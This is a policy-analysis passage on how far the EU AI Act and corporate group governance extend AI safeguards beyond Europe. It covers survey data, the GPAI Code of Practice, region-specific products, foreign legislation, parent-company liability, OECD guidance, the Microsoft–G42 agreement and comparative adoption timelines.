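In 2022, two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign legislatures. They thought large American technology firms with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules outside Europe, to avoid the cost of a second version.

In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by the American think tank Brookings, Alex Engler argued that the Act would affect AI in regulated products and on international online platforms, but would matter much less for systems that companies build for one place or one client. Another Brookings analysis, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, similarly predicted that the Act would add to the EU's influence over some platforms but otherwise "only moderately shape international regulation".

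Almada and Radu argued in *Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act's design, which follows the model of a product-safety law, could limit the EU's wider aim of promoting its values abroad. A foreign company or government might copy the technical procedures and leave out the protection of people's rights.

Nobody can test the main forecast yet, because the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027. Engler's forecast of limited effects looks better so far, but the rules that might cause larger effects are not yet in force. The fairest test will come in 2028 or later, when researchers can check whether American firms sell the same hiring software in Ohio as in Germany.

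The 2022 forecasts were also based on a draft that had no chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that now puts the most pressure on American developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed that draft in 2021, and the Parliament and the member states added the chapter during the negotiations.

### Which companies cite the Act?

The largest dataset on the Act's influence comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a survey of 2,972 large companies worldwide. Only 13% publicly said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the EU AI Act, 12% named NIST's framework and 10% named the ISO/IEC standards. Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

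These percentages describe a small group: 13% of 2,972 companies is about 386, 53% of those is about 205, and 47% of those is about 96. Roughly 3% of the sample are therefore non-EU companies that cite the Act. The survey included 676 companies from Europe excluding Britain, so at least 16% of EU companies cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of companies outside the EU. The Foundation's analysts describe the effect as "not yet broad-based", and these figures support that description.

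It is also unclear how many of the 96 follow the Act by choice. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it, but also explains that it applies to any organisation whose systems are used in the EU. A company based in California can therefore still be covered. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, and more than half of those are in information technology. British, Swiss and Norwegian firms account for much of the rest. These are the kinds of company most likely to sell AI in the EU, and for those that do, citing the Act may show only that they know about their legal obligations.

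To find a Brussels effect, researchers would have to separate companies that must comply with the Act from those that needn't, then check whether the first group gives customers outside Europe the same protection as those in Europe. The survey data covers neither point. Some companies may also cite the Act because they have joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, invites firms inside and outside Europe to comply with the Act's key obligations.

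The survey's data collection also limits what it can show about practice. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in an answer only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. The survey recorded companies that published nothing on a topic as giving insufficient information, so it misses any that review their AI systems carefully but don't publish anything about it. It also can't detect companies that publish a policy and don't follow it.

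The survey's most quoted figure on safety is that only 12.4% of the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. The other 87.6% either said they had no such policy or said nothing, so the true share with a policy is probably higher. The share where somebody actually watches the systems could be higher or lower than 12.4%. Hajdari describes the policy as requiring a human to review individual decisions, which is stricter than the survey's wording. Checking a dashboard once a month counts as overseeing the system, but it falls short of the review of each loan refusal that the invented bank's parent demands. Hajdari adds that nearly half of the companies with a policy had not worked out how it would operate.

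Other answers suggest that companies publish statements about AI far more readily than evidence of the work behind them. About 44% said they had an AI strategy and 40% reported oversight by the board or a board committee, but only 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. A company without a register would struggle to tell a regulator which of its systems are high-risk. Of the 836 companies that reported any impact assessment, 28.7% (about 240 companies, or 8% of the sample) also reported a policy on human oversight.

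Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better on strategy, board oversight and openness about data than EU companies that cited it. This is more likely a selection effect than evidence that the Act improves foreign firms. Non-EU companies that publicly align themselves with a European law are unusual, and probably have large legal departments and many European customers. EU companies did better on training: 49.4% offered staff courses on AI or new skills, compared with 40.6% of the non-EU group. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Almada and Radu feared roughly this outcome, though EU companies have the same gap.

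Another limitation is that the data describes companies in 2025, when the high-risk rules were more than a year away under the original timetable and no European standard existed. A company that claimed to follow the Act then could only have been preparing for most of it. That preparation has some value, but there were very few requirements in place that an auditor could have checked.

### The Code of Practice

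The Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way.

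Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The Commission's list now has 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. About half of the 21 are based outside the EU, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, says that the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that any model it sells in the EU complies.

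Nobody seems to have measured whether signatories apply the Code's measures worldwide, but at least one commitment would be hard to apply only to European users, because users everywhere share the same model. It requires a company to decide who owns each serious risk, who oversees its management, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

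OpenAI's arrangements suggest a limit to the Code's effects outside Europe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework explaining how its practices meet both the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the framework makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for overseeing the EU duties and an American one for the Californian duties. OpenAI may apply the same tests everywhere, but no OpenAI company is legally accountable to people in countries without such a law.

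OpenAI's rules for users also depend partly on location. In its customer guide *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says it expects customers to avoid the practices the Act bans "where the EU AI Act applies". For example, an employer outside the EU that wants to read its workers' emotions from video would have to check local law or OpenAI's general usage rules to see whether it may. This resembles the pattern in the privacy studies, where companies shared their documents across borders more readily than they changed how they treated users.

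It is harder to show that the Code caused any of these practices. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, before the Act had passed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what companies already did, which makes sense only because the Code's drafters were partly describing existing practice. For these companies, the Code may mostly have made voluntary practices hard to drop.

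Pressure from its own government can also lead a company to adopt similar practices. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The pledge centres on independent audits and strong internal controls. Meta thus promised the American president some of the same kinds of safeguard it had refused to accept in the European Code. Enforcement may explain the difference, since a morally binding pledge carries no fine.

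The EU has been able to enforce its rules for AI model providers since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, gained its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the Office, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the new requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have used that period to prepare.

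The Act may help people outside Europe most through the questions the EU's AI Office asks developers. If those questions reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards, the developer will probably correct the model for everyone. But the Office works for the EU, and it has no reason to ask about a fault that appears only in Bengali.

### Products that differ by region

Companies can also respond to EU rules by giving Europeans a different product or none. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an essay critical of the Act from a Saudi-backed foundation, describes late launches in the EU, products with features removed, and open models that developers held back. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article much friendlier to the Act, also says American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

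Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features from the EU that year, and they reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025. The licence for its Llama 4 models, published the next month, gave no rights to companies based in the EU, so they could not build on the models, although their staff could use American products that contained them.

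None of these delays is evidence of the AI Act's effects. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta's assistant ran into objections from the Irish data-protection regulator. But the delays show that AI companies can easily treat Europe as a separate market. They also show that a company can leave the EU market for nine months at a modest cost, which weakens the theory behind the Brussels effect, because the theory assumes that the market is too valuable to leave. Such a delay gives no protection to anyone outside Europe.

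In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were making sexualised pictures of real people. X, the social network on which Grok runs, said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. It also announced a block on generating such images from scratch, but only in places where they were illegal.

A location block like this costs very little. In the earlier example of a firm with 200 million euros of revenue outside the EU, a block costing 50,000 euros a year would lower the break-even point from 1.5% of that revenue to 0.025%. Almost any loss of revenue would then lead the firm to limit the restriction to Europe.

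The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, will be a good test. It covers systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them when the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The amending law lists measures a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A provider that removes the material from its training data will probably do so for every country, because training a second model is expensive, while one that relies on a filter can quickly switch it off outside the EU. Researchers could find out which companies do this by sending the same requests from Paris and from a country without such a ban, much as the privacy researchers did with cookies.

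### Few governments have copied the Act

The Act could also protect people abroad if their governments passed similar laws. *EU AI Act*, by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf in Privacy Laws & Business, counts this copying and the Act's direct reach over foreign firms as two separate Brussels effects. The direct reach is certain because the Act provides for it, but copying depends on foreign legislatures, and there has been little of it so far.

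CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to the EU's risk-based model. Canada's bill lapsed when a session of Parliament ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Greenleaf points to Chile, which has also been considering a bill.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and is one of the first general AI laws outside the EU. It puts special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025 that also sort systems by risk. None of the three laws closely copies the EU's, and governments could have decided on their own to regulate riskier uses more strictly. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before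 the EU had finished negotiating its Act.

Some African governments have borrowed from sources other than the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, like those of Kenya and Ghana, drew explicitly on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO has an interest in saying so, but the choice makes sense for a government that wants principles quickly. A voluntary text needs no inspectors, testing bodies or technical standards, which the EU itself has struggled to get ready.

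European privacy law has spread more widely than the AI Act, but it has had more time, and it offered governments such as Canada's easier transfers of Europeans' data in return for similar protections. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. Exporters must meet it to sell in the EU whatever laws their own country passes, so their government gains little by copying it. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules has probably also made other countries more cautious.

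Critics of the EU model think this caution is wise. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, argues that countries in the Global South should write flexible rules to suit their own interests, because European rules impose high costs on economies at a different stage of development. This argument is somewhat convincing for a country with few regulators, but less so for one whose citizens already depend on unchecked foreign software for loans or jobs.

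Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), finds that the Act's influence abroad fits the theory of *experimentalist governance* better than the Brussels effect. In this theory, governments agree on broad aims, try different rules and revise them after comparing the results. If Crum is right, counting the laws that copy the Act is a poor way to measure its influence, because a government may learn from the Act and decide to avoid parts of it. That kind of influence is also very hard to prove, since almost any foreign law could count as a response to the Act.

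## Which laws and contracts make a parent company answer for AI use abroad?

Where a host country has no AI law, the parent company's own country normally won't hold the parent responsible for what its subsidiary does. A parent is a shareholder, and under *limited liability* a shareholder can lose the money it invested but doesn't have to pay the company's debts or compensate people the company harms. If the invented bank's subsidiary wrongly refuses thousands of loans and the resulting claims bankrupt it, the parent loses its shares and the applicants may get nothing. Courts rarely set this rule aside, for example when an owner uses a company to escape an obligation the owner already had.

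Laws that make a parent company answer for harm involving a foreign subsidiary hold it responsible for its own conduct and leave limited liability in place. None of the main binding laws expressly requires a parent to check how a foreign subsidiary uses AI. French and German law come closest, because they require large companies to look for serious harm in the subsidiaries they control, whatever its cause. The documents that cover AI within corporate groups in the most detail are voluntary.

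### What a parent takes on by supervising

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed about 1,800 Zambian villagers to sue Vedanta Resources, the British parent of a mining group, in England. They alleged that a copper mine run by its subsidiary had polluted their water and land. The court held that a parent's duty of care to people affected by its subsidiary's work depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm, and that ownership alone doesn't create this duty. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the same court let Nigerian communities pursue Shell's parent company over oil spills, and rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never create such a duty.

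Lord Briggs, who wrote the Vedanta judgment, described several ways in which a group policy can expose the parent to liability. The policy may contain a mistake that subsidiaries copy. The parent may train and supervise the subsidiary's staff to make sure they follow the policy. Or it may tell the public that it supervises its subsidiaries and then fail to do so.

The first of these fits shared software well. If the bank's head office builds a biased lending model and makes every subsidiary use it, the mistake is the parent's own. Practices built into shared software carry over best within a company, but they may also expose the parent to the most legal risk.

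The rulings give cautious lawyers some reason to advise a parent company to supervise its subsidiaries less, since a parent that neither supervises them nor claims to is harder to sue. Iberdrola asks its companies to follow the AI principles "in accordance with their autonomy", which would reduce this legal exposure, whether or not that was the intention. But a parent that stays away would learn about a faulty system late, perhaps from press reports. A parent that advertises strict AI oversight across the group also takes a legal risk if it doesn't carry out that oversight.

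Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and in 2025 the High Court was still deciding preliminary questions in the Shell case. The claims also concerned polluted land and water, whereas someone who is refused a loan has usually lost only money, which English negligence law rarely compensates. A patient injured by a hospital group's diagnostic software would have a much stronger case.

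### European duties to look for harm

France's 2017 "duty of vigilance" law requires a large company to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must include regular assessments of the subsidiaries the company controls. Germany's supply-chain law, which has applied since 2023, treats a foreign subsidiary as part of the parent's own business if the parent has decisive influence over it.

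The EU followed in 2024 with a directive on corporate due diligence. White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains that companies must identify, assess and address harm to people and the environment across their operations and supply chains. The EU then narrowed the directive before it applied to anyone. The amending law took effect in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* notes that a group as a whole can also meet the directive's thresholds, in which case the duties fall on its ultimate parent.

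| | France | Germany | EU directive as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2017 | 2023 | July 2029 |
| Who is bound | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; others with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Duty towards foreign subsidiaries | Map the risks and assess subsidiaries regularly | Analyse the risks every year | Find where harm is likeliest and most severe, then examine those areas in depth |
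| If the company fails | Court orders with recurring penalties; victims can sue | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies; no new right to sue | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; right to sue left to national law |

These general duties apply to AI when a system causes a kind of harm that the law covers. The EU directive lists unequal treatment in employment, so from 2029 it would cover hiring software at ScottishPower Renewables that screened out women. Iberdrola is well above both thresholds and would have to check its Scottish company for risks. A biased lending model is a harder case, because the directive lists discrimination at work but not in credit. The bank's customers would have to rely on a broader clause that covers abuses of other human rights if the company could have foreseen them.

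Even when the directive covers an AI system, head office may never have to examine it. A company starts with a broad scan based only on reasonably available information, then looks closely only where harm is most likely and most severe. An energy group that buys solar panels, for example, may find a risk of forced labour among its suppliers. Recruitment software in Glasgow will look minor by comparison, and the group could follow the directive without ever testing it. This approach makes sense for preventing harm in general, but ordinary AI problems will often come last.

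The amendments also reduce how often companies must check whether their measures work, from every year to once every five years, according to Accountancy Europe (2026), the European accountants' federation. A bank could replace its lending model several times between checks. Companies must check sooner if they have reason to think their measures have stopped working, but a head office that receives only signed forms may never have such a reason.

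For a group with a turnover of 5 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 150 million euros, less than half the AI Act's maximum for the worst breaches. The EU also dropped its plan for a common right to sue, so whether a victim in Lima can get compensation will depend on which European country the parent is based in.

In 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal group, to improve its plan because its map of risks was too general, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. By that standard, a company that uses AI to make serious decisions abroad probably couldn't just list "risks from artificial intelligence" in its plan. A French parent that identified an AI risk would have to assess the subsidiaries concerned. This is the closest thing in force to a duty to check AI inside a foreign subsidiary, but it applies only if the parent names the risk or a court finds that it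 should have.

German law has a similar effect on AI used in hiring or managing staff because it also protects equal treatment at work. In 2025 the German government proposed ending companies' duty to report on their checks and limiting fines to serious breaches. Both countries must bring their laws into line with the EU directive by July 2028, and could cover fewer companies when they do.

### California and New York

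Two American states have laws specifically for frontier developers, which cover AI in much more detail than the European laws do but subsidiaries in less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their *affiliates*, exceeds $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

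A laboratory earning $40 million a year would be far below the threshold on its own, but it counts as "large" if it belongs to a foreign group earning $6 billion, because its affiliates' revenue is included. Without this rule, a group could avoid the law by putting its model development into a company with few sales. The duties fall only on the company that trained the model, not on the parent or sister company whose revenue made it "large".

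A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether to release a model, protects the weights and makes sure that staff carry out the framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definition isn't limited to harm in California, so it could cover a disaster abroad, but it wouldn't cover an unfair loan refusal in Dhaka.

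California's law doesn't make clear which rules apply when a developer gives its model to a foreign subsidiary. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but doesn't specify whether a subsidiary counts as one. If it does, the developer must publish a report on the model when it hands the model over. If it doesn't, the subsidiary's work is probably internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The second reading comes closer to requiring the developer to check on its foreign offices, because it can't properly assess internal use without knowing what they do with the model. But the law doesn't require the developer to inspect those offices or audit their staff.

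The framework could fill this gap if the developer chose to include foreign offices in it. California could then fine the developer for ignoring its own rule about an office in Singapore. But the developer decides what to promise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standard and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. As with the Vedanta ruling, a company that promises less has less to answer for, although it must still cover all ten topics.

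Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case over these duties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm, so it gives a victim abroad no claim for compensation.

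The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety incidents if they report a danger. That may not help an engineer at a foreign subsidiary who sees a colleague bypass a control, because the protection covers the developer's own employees and the subsidiary is a separate company.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the original version, uses the same definition of affiliates and revenue threshold as California's law. It is stricter in requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker,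 lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The act would therefore not cover a model that a group trains and offers only in Asia, even if the parent company's head office were in Manhattan.

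### Guidance for prosecutors and companies

The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors to ask how companies manage AI. Under American law a company can be guilty of a crime its employees commit, and prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps them judge how seriously a company tried to prevent the crime. The September 2024 edition lists questions about whether the company has assessed the risks of the technology it uses, especially new technology, who is accountable for AI, how the company monitors it, and what standard of human decision-making it compares the system with. Other questions cover foreign subsidiaries generally, such as whether language barriers keep staff there from understanding the company's policies.

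The US Justice Department's AI compliance guidance does not have the force of law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* notes. A parent that never looks at its subsidiaries' AI breaks no rule. It only risks harsher treatment if a crime occurs, such as a foreign office using AI to produce false invoices that hide bribes. A biased lending model abroad would not normally be a federal crime.

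The department's Criminal Division left the 2024 guidance in place when it revised its wider policies on corporate crime in May 2025, but it can change it without a vote in Congress. The questions probably carry less weight now than in 2024, because the department has brought fewer bribery cases against companies, and a board is less likely to heed a compliance officer's warning about prosecution if it doesn't think prosecution is a real possibility.

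The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises give the most direct guidance on AI inside a multinational. They are voluntary recommendations from more than 50 governments, which last updated them in 2023, and are annexed to the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976). They cover both parent and local companies, which should help one another according to how responsibility is actually divided within the group. Under this approach, a parent that controls a subsidiary's lending software shouldn't leave the subsidiary to deal with its faults.

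On 19 February 2026, the OECD published the guidance that applies these recommendations to AI, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD advises companies to give the board and senior managers responsibility, to keep business units aligned through shared committees, and to reflect AI policies in staff evaluations. Companies that develop or run AI systems should keep an up-to-date register of them. This advice closely matches the corporate route.

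Even this guidance doesn't explicitly call for inspections abroad. It recommends that companies track whether their measures work, and mentions internal or outside audits only as an example. It also recommends that they take account of the legal independence some bodies in a group may have under local law. Where local law conflicts with the Guidelines, a company should follow the Guidelines as far as it can without breaking that law. For instance, if the bank's subsidiary can't legally collect data on ethnicity, it would have to look for another way to test for bias.

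In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, criticises the OECD's guidance for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it wouldn't go out of date. That is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but it gives little help to a manager who doesn't know what could go wrong.

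Each government that has joined the Guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints. Anyone can complain about a company's operations anywhere in the world to the office in its home country. An applicant refused a loan in Dhaka could therefore complain in the bank's home country, even though Bangladesh hasn't joined the Guidelines. The office can offer mediation and make recommendations, and it must publish a final statement. It can't fine the bank or order it to reconsider the loan.

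Some governments have turned this guidance into law. Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, requires larger companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and working conditions in line with the OECD Guidelines, and lets anyone ask a company in writing how it deals with harm. Someone in Bangladesh could use it to ask Telenor about an AI system at its subsidiary Grameenphone. Telenor would have to answer, at least if the system threatened human rights or working conditions, but the act doesn't specify what companies must do about AI.

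### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

A company without a controlling stake can try to get by contract what a parent could order. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, for a minority stake and a board seat. American officials worried that advanced technology might reach China through G42, which had done business with Chinese suppliers. The two companies therefore made a binding agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, on how G42 would protect and use the technology.

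Microsoft and G42 don't appear to have published their agreement, so its terms are known mainly from what the companies and officials have told the press. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud service. The agreement also covers security, customer vetting, and responsible use of AI. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on the Emirati courts.

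These terms are stronger than most owners' AI policies. Iberdrola's policy has no published penalty for a subsidiary that ignores it, while G42 could lose money and, in the worst case, access to the servers its products run on. The OECD guidance recommends this kind of leverage over products a company has already sold, suggesting that the company could restrict updates, customer support or servers if a buyer causes harm.

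It is much harder to tell whether G42 has kept its promises. In November 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the agreement as a foundation of the company's growing investment in the Emirates, but he sits on G42's board and Microsoft wants to keep selling there. Neither company appears to have published an independent audit. The American government has kept approving chip exports to Microsoft's Emirati data centres, but this is weak evidence that officials were satisfied, since they may also have had diplomatic reasons.

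Export licences are probably a stronger sanction than contractual penalties. If G42 leaked protected technology, the US government could refuse to license the next shipment of chips, which would cost both companies far more. That threat gives Microsoft a strong reason to watch for leaks to China, but much less reason to check whether a G42 system treats people in Abu Dhabi fairly. If the system wrongly flagged someone there for fraud, that person would normally have no claim under the companies' agreement either, because usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

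## Does the corporate route work faster than national law, and whom does it miss?

Suppose the invented bank's head office and the parliament of a country where it lends decide in the same month that a person must review every automated loan refusal. Which rule reaches applicants first depends on which of three clocks we use. The *paper clock* stops when the foreign unit has the rule in writing, the *practice clock* when staff follow it, and the *checking clock* when someone from outside the unit checks whether they do.

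Comparing the date a company emails out a policy with the date a regulator can first issue fines makes the company look faster than it is, because it compares an announcement with the start of enforcement. A head office can email a policy to every subsidiary in an afternoon, so it will nearly always appear faster than national law by this measure.

### Company dates and government dates

Few companies publish enough to measure all three timelines. AstraZeneca comes closest. Its outside auditors started work about a year and a half after the company began drafting its AI principles, and the company spent about a year of that time putting them into practice.

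Amazon's cloud business, AWS, moved faster but covered less. ISO and IEC published the ISO/IEC 42001 standard in December 2023, and AWS announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024. Certifiers audit before they issue a certificate, so the first outside check came within 11 months of the standard's publication. AWS passed its first yearly follow-up audit in November 2025. It may have worked this way long before anyone audited it, so these dates don't show when it adopted the practices.

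South Korea's parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took full effect on 22 January 2026 (MLex, *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned*, 2026) after nearly 13 months of preparation (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the responsible ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least another year.

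Vietnam's parliament passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect 81 days later. Article 35, as translated in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), gives systems already in use another 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law* (2026) lists those deadlines as 1 March and 1 September 2027. If the bank's lending model was already running in Hanoi, its managers have until September 2027 to comply.

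Japan's parliament was quicker still, passing an AI act on 28 May 2025. Its last chapters took effect on 1 September, according to GRIP's *How global companies can contend with Japan and EU AI guidance*. But White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the act mainly promotes research and carries no monetary penalties, so regulators have little to enforce.

In the United States, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills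 on frontier AI, none of which was law.

| Rule | On paper | Practice due or under way | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's AI principles | November 2020 | During 2021, unevenly | Last quarter of 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 at AWS | Standard published December 2023 | Not known | By November 2024, then November 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Mostly deferred until at least 2027 |
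| Japan's AI act | 28 May 2025 | 1 September 2025, largely voluntary | No penalties |
| Vietnam's AI law | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 for new systems; 1 March or 1 September 2027 for existing ones | Inspections allowed, but no date set |
| US federal frontier bills | Not yet law | None | None under the bills |

For governments, the third column gives the date when a duty begins, and companies may not comply until well after that. Even so, the companies' lead is smaller than one might expect. South Korean firms had about as long to prepare for their law as AstraZeneca spent embedding its own principles. Companies' main advantage is that they can adopt rules sooner. A board can agree a policy at its next meeting, while South Korea's earlier AI bills lapsed when the previous parliament's term ended in May 2024.

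A law can also be in force while its coverage is unclear. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, a lawyer named Kang Ji-won described a case much like that of the invented bank. The Korean act regulates businesses that "provide" AI. A lender that builds its own model to screen applicants could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. Applicants might then have no right to learn that software had been used to assess them. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang said the act needed clearer wording but didn't claim such lenders were exempt. A head office could order a review of every refusal without waiting for the legislature to clarify the act.

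### How fast did ISO 14001 spread?

The environmental standard ISO 14001 has a much longer record than anything in AI. These figures come from Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, Berliner and Prakash's *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, and, for 2024, GlobalSTD's survey summary.

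| Year | Certificates | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Standard launched | |
| 2001 | Nearly 40,000 | More than half the world's countries |
| 2006 | 129,199 | 140 countries |
| 2009 | Over 220,000 | Over 150 countries |
| 2024 | 676,232, covering 1,176,389 sites | |

The totals are rough. Mesopartner, a consultancy, explains that important certifiers took part in the survey in some years but not others, and that some reported the number of certificates when ISO had asked for the number of sites.

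Certification reached 150 countries in 13 years, which few laws do, but a country counts if it has even one certificate. In 2006, ten countries held about 72% of all certificates, while the other 130 shared roughly 36,000, an average of about 280 each. Many certificates also had nothing to do with a parent company. General Motors, Ford and BMW required them of overseas suppliers, and many local firms sought them to win orders.

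Most industrial countries already regulated pollution when the standard appeared in 1996, and poorer ones often had laws that officials didn't enforce. Berliner and Prakash studied 129 countries from 1997 to 2009 and found that foreign investment and exports encouraged certification only where regulation was poor, which they measured by corruption. They argue that a company operating under weak inspectors needs some way to convince customers and campaigners at home that it isn't bribing its way out of the rules. Their finding narrows Prakash and Potoski's earlier one that certification spread along investment ties. Multinationals were ahead of the enforcement of pollution laws, but not ahead of the laws themselves.

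ISO/IEC 42001 would need nearly 40,000 certificates by the end of 2028 to keep pace with ISO 14001, and there is no sign of that so far. Accredited certifiers have been slow to appear. BSI, the British standards body, became the first certifier with British accreditation for the AI standard in November 2025, almost two years after the standard was published (BSI, 2025).

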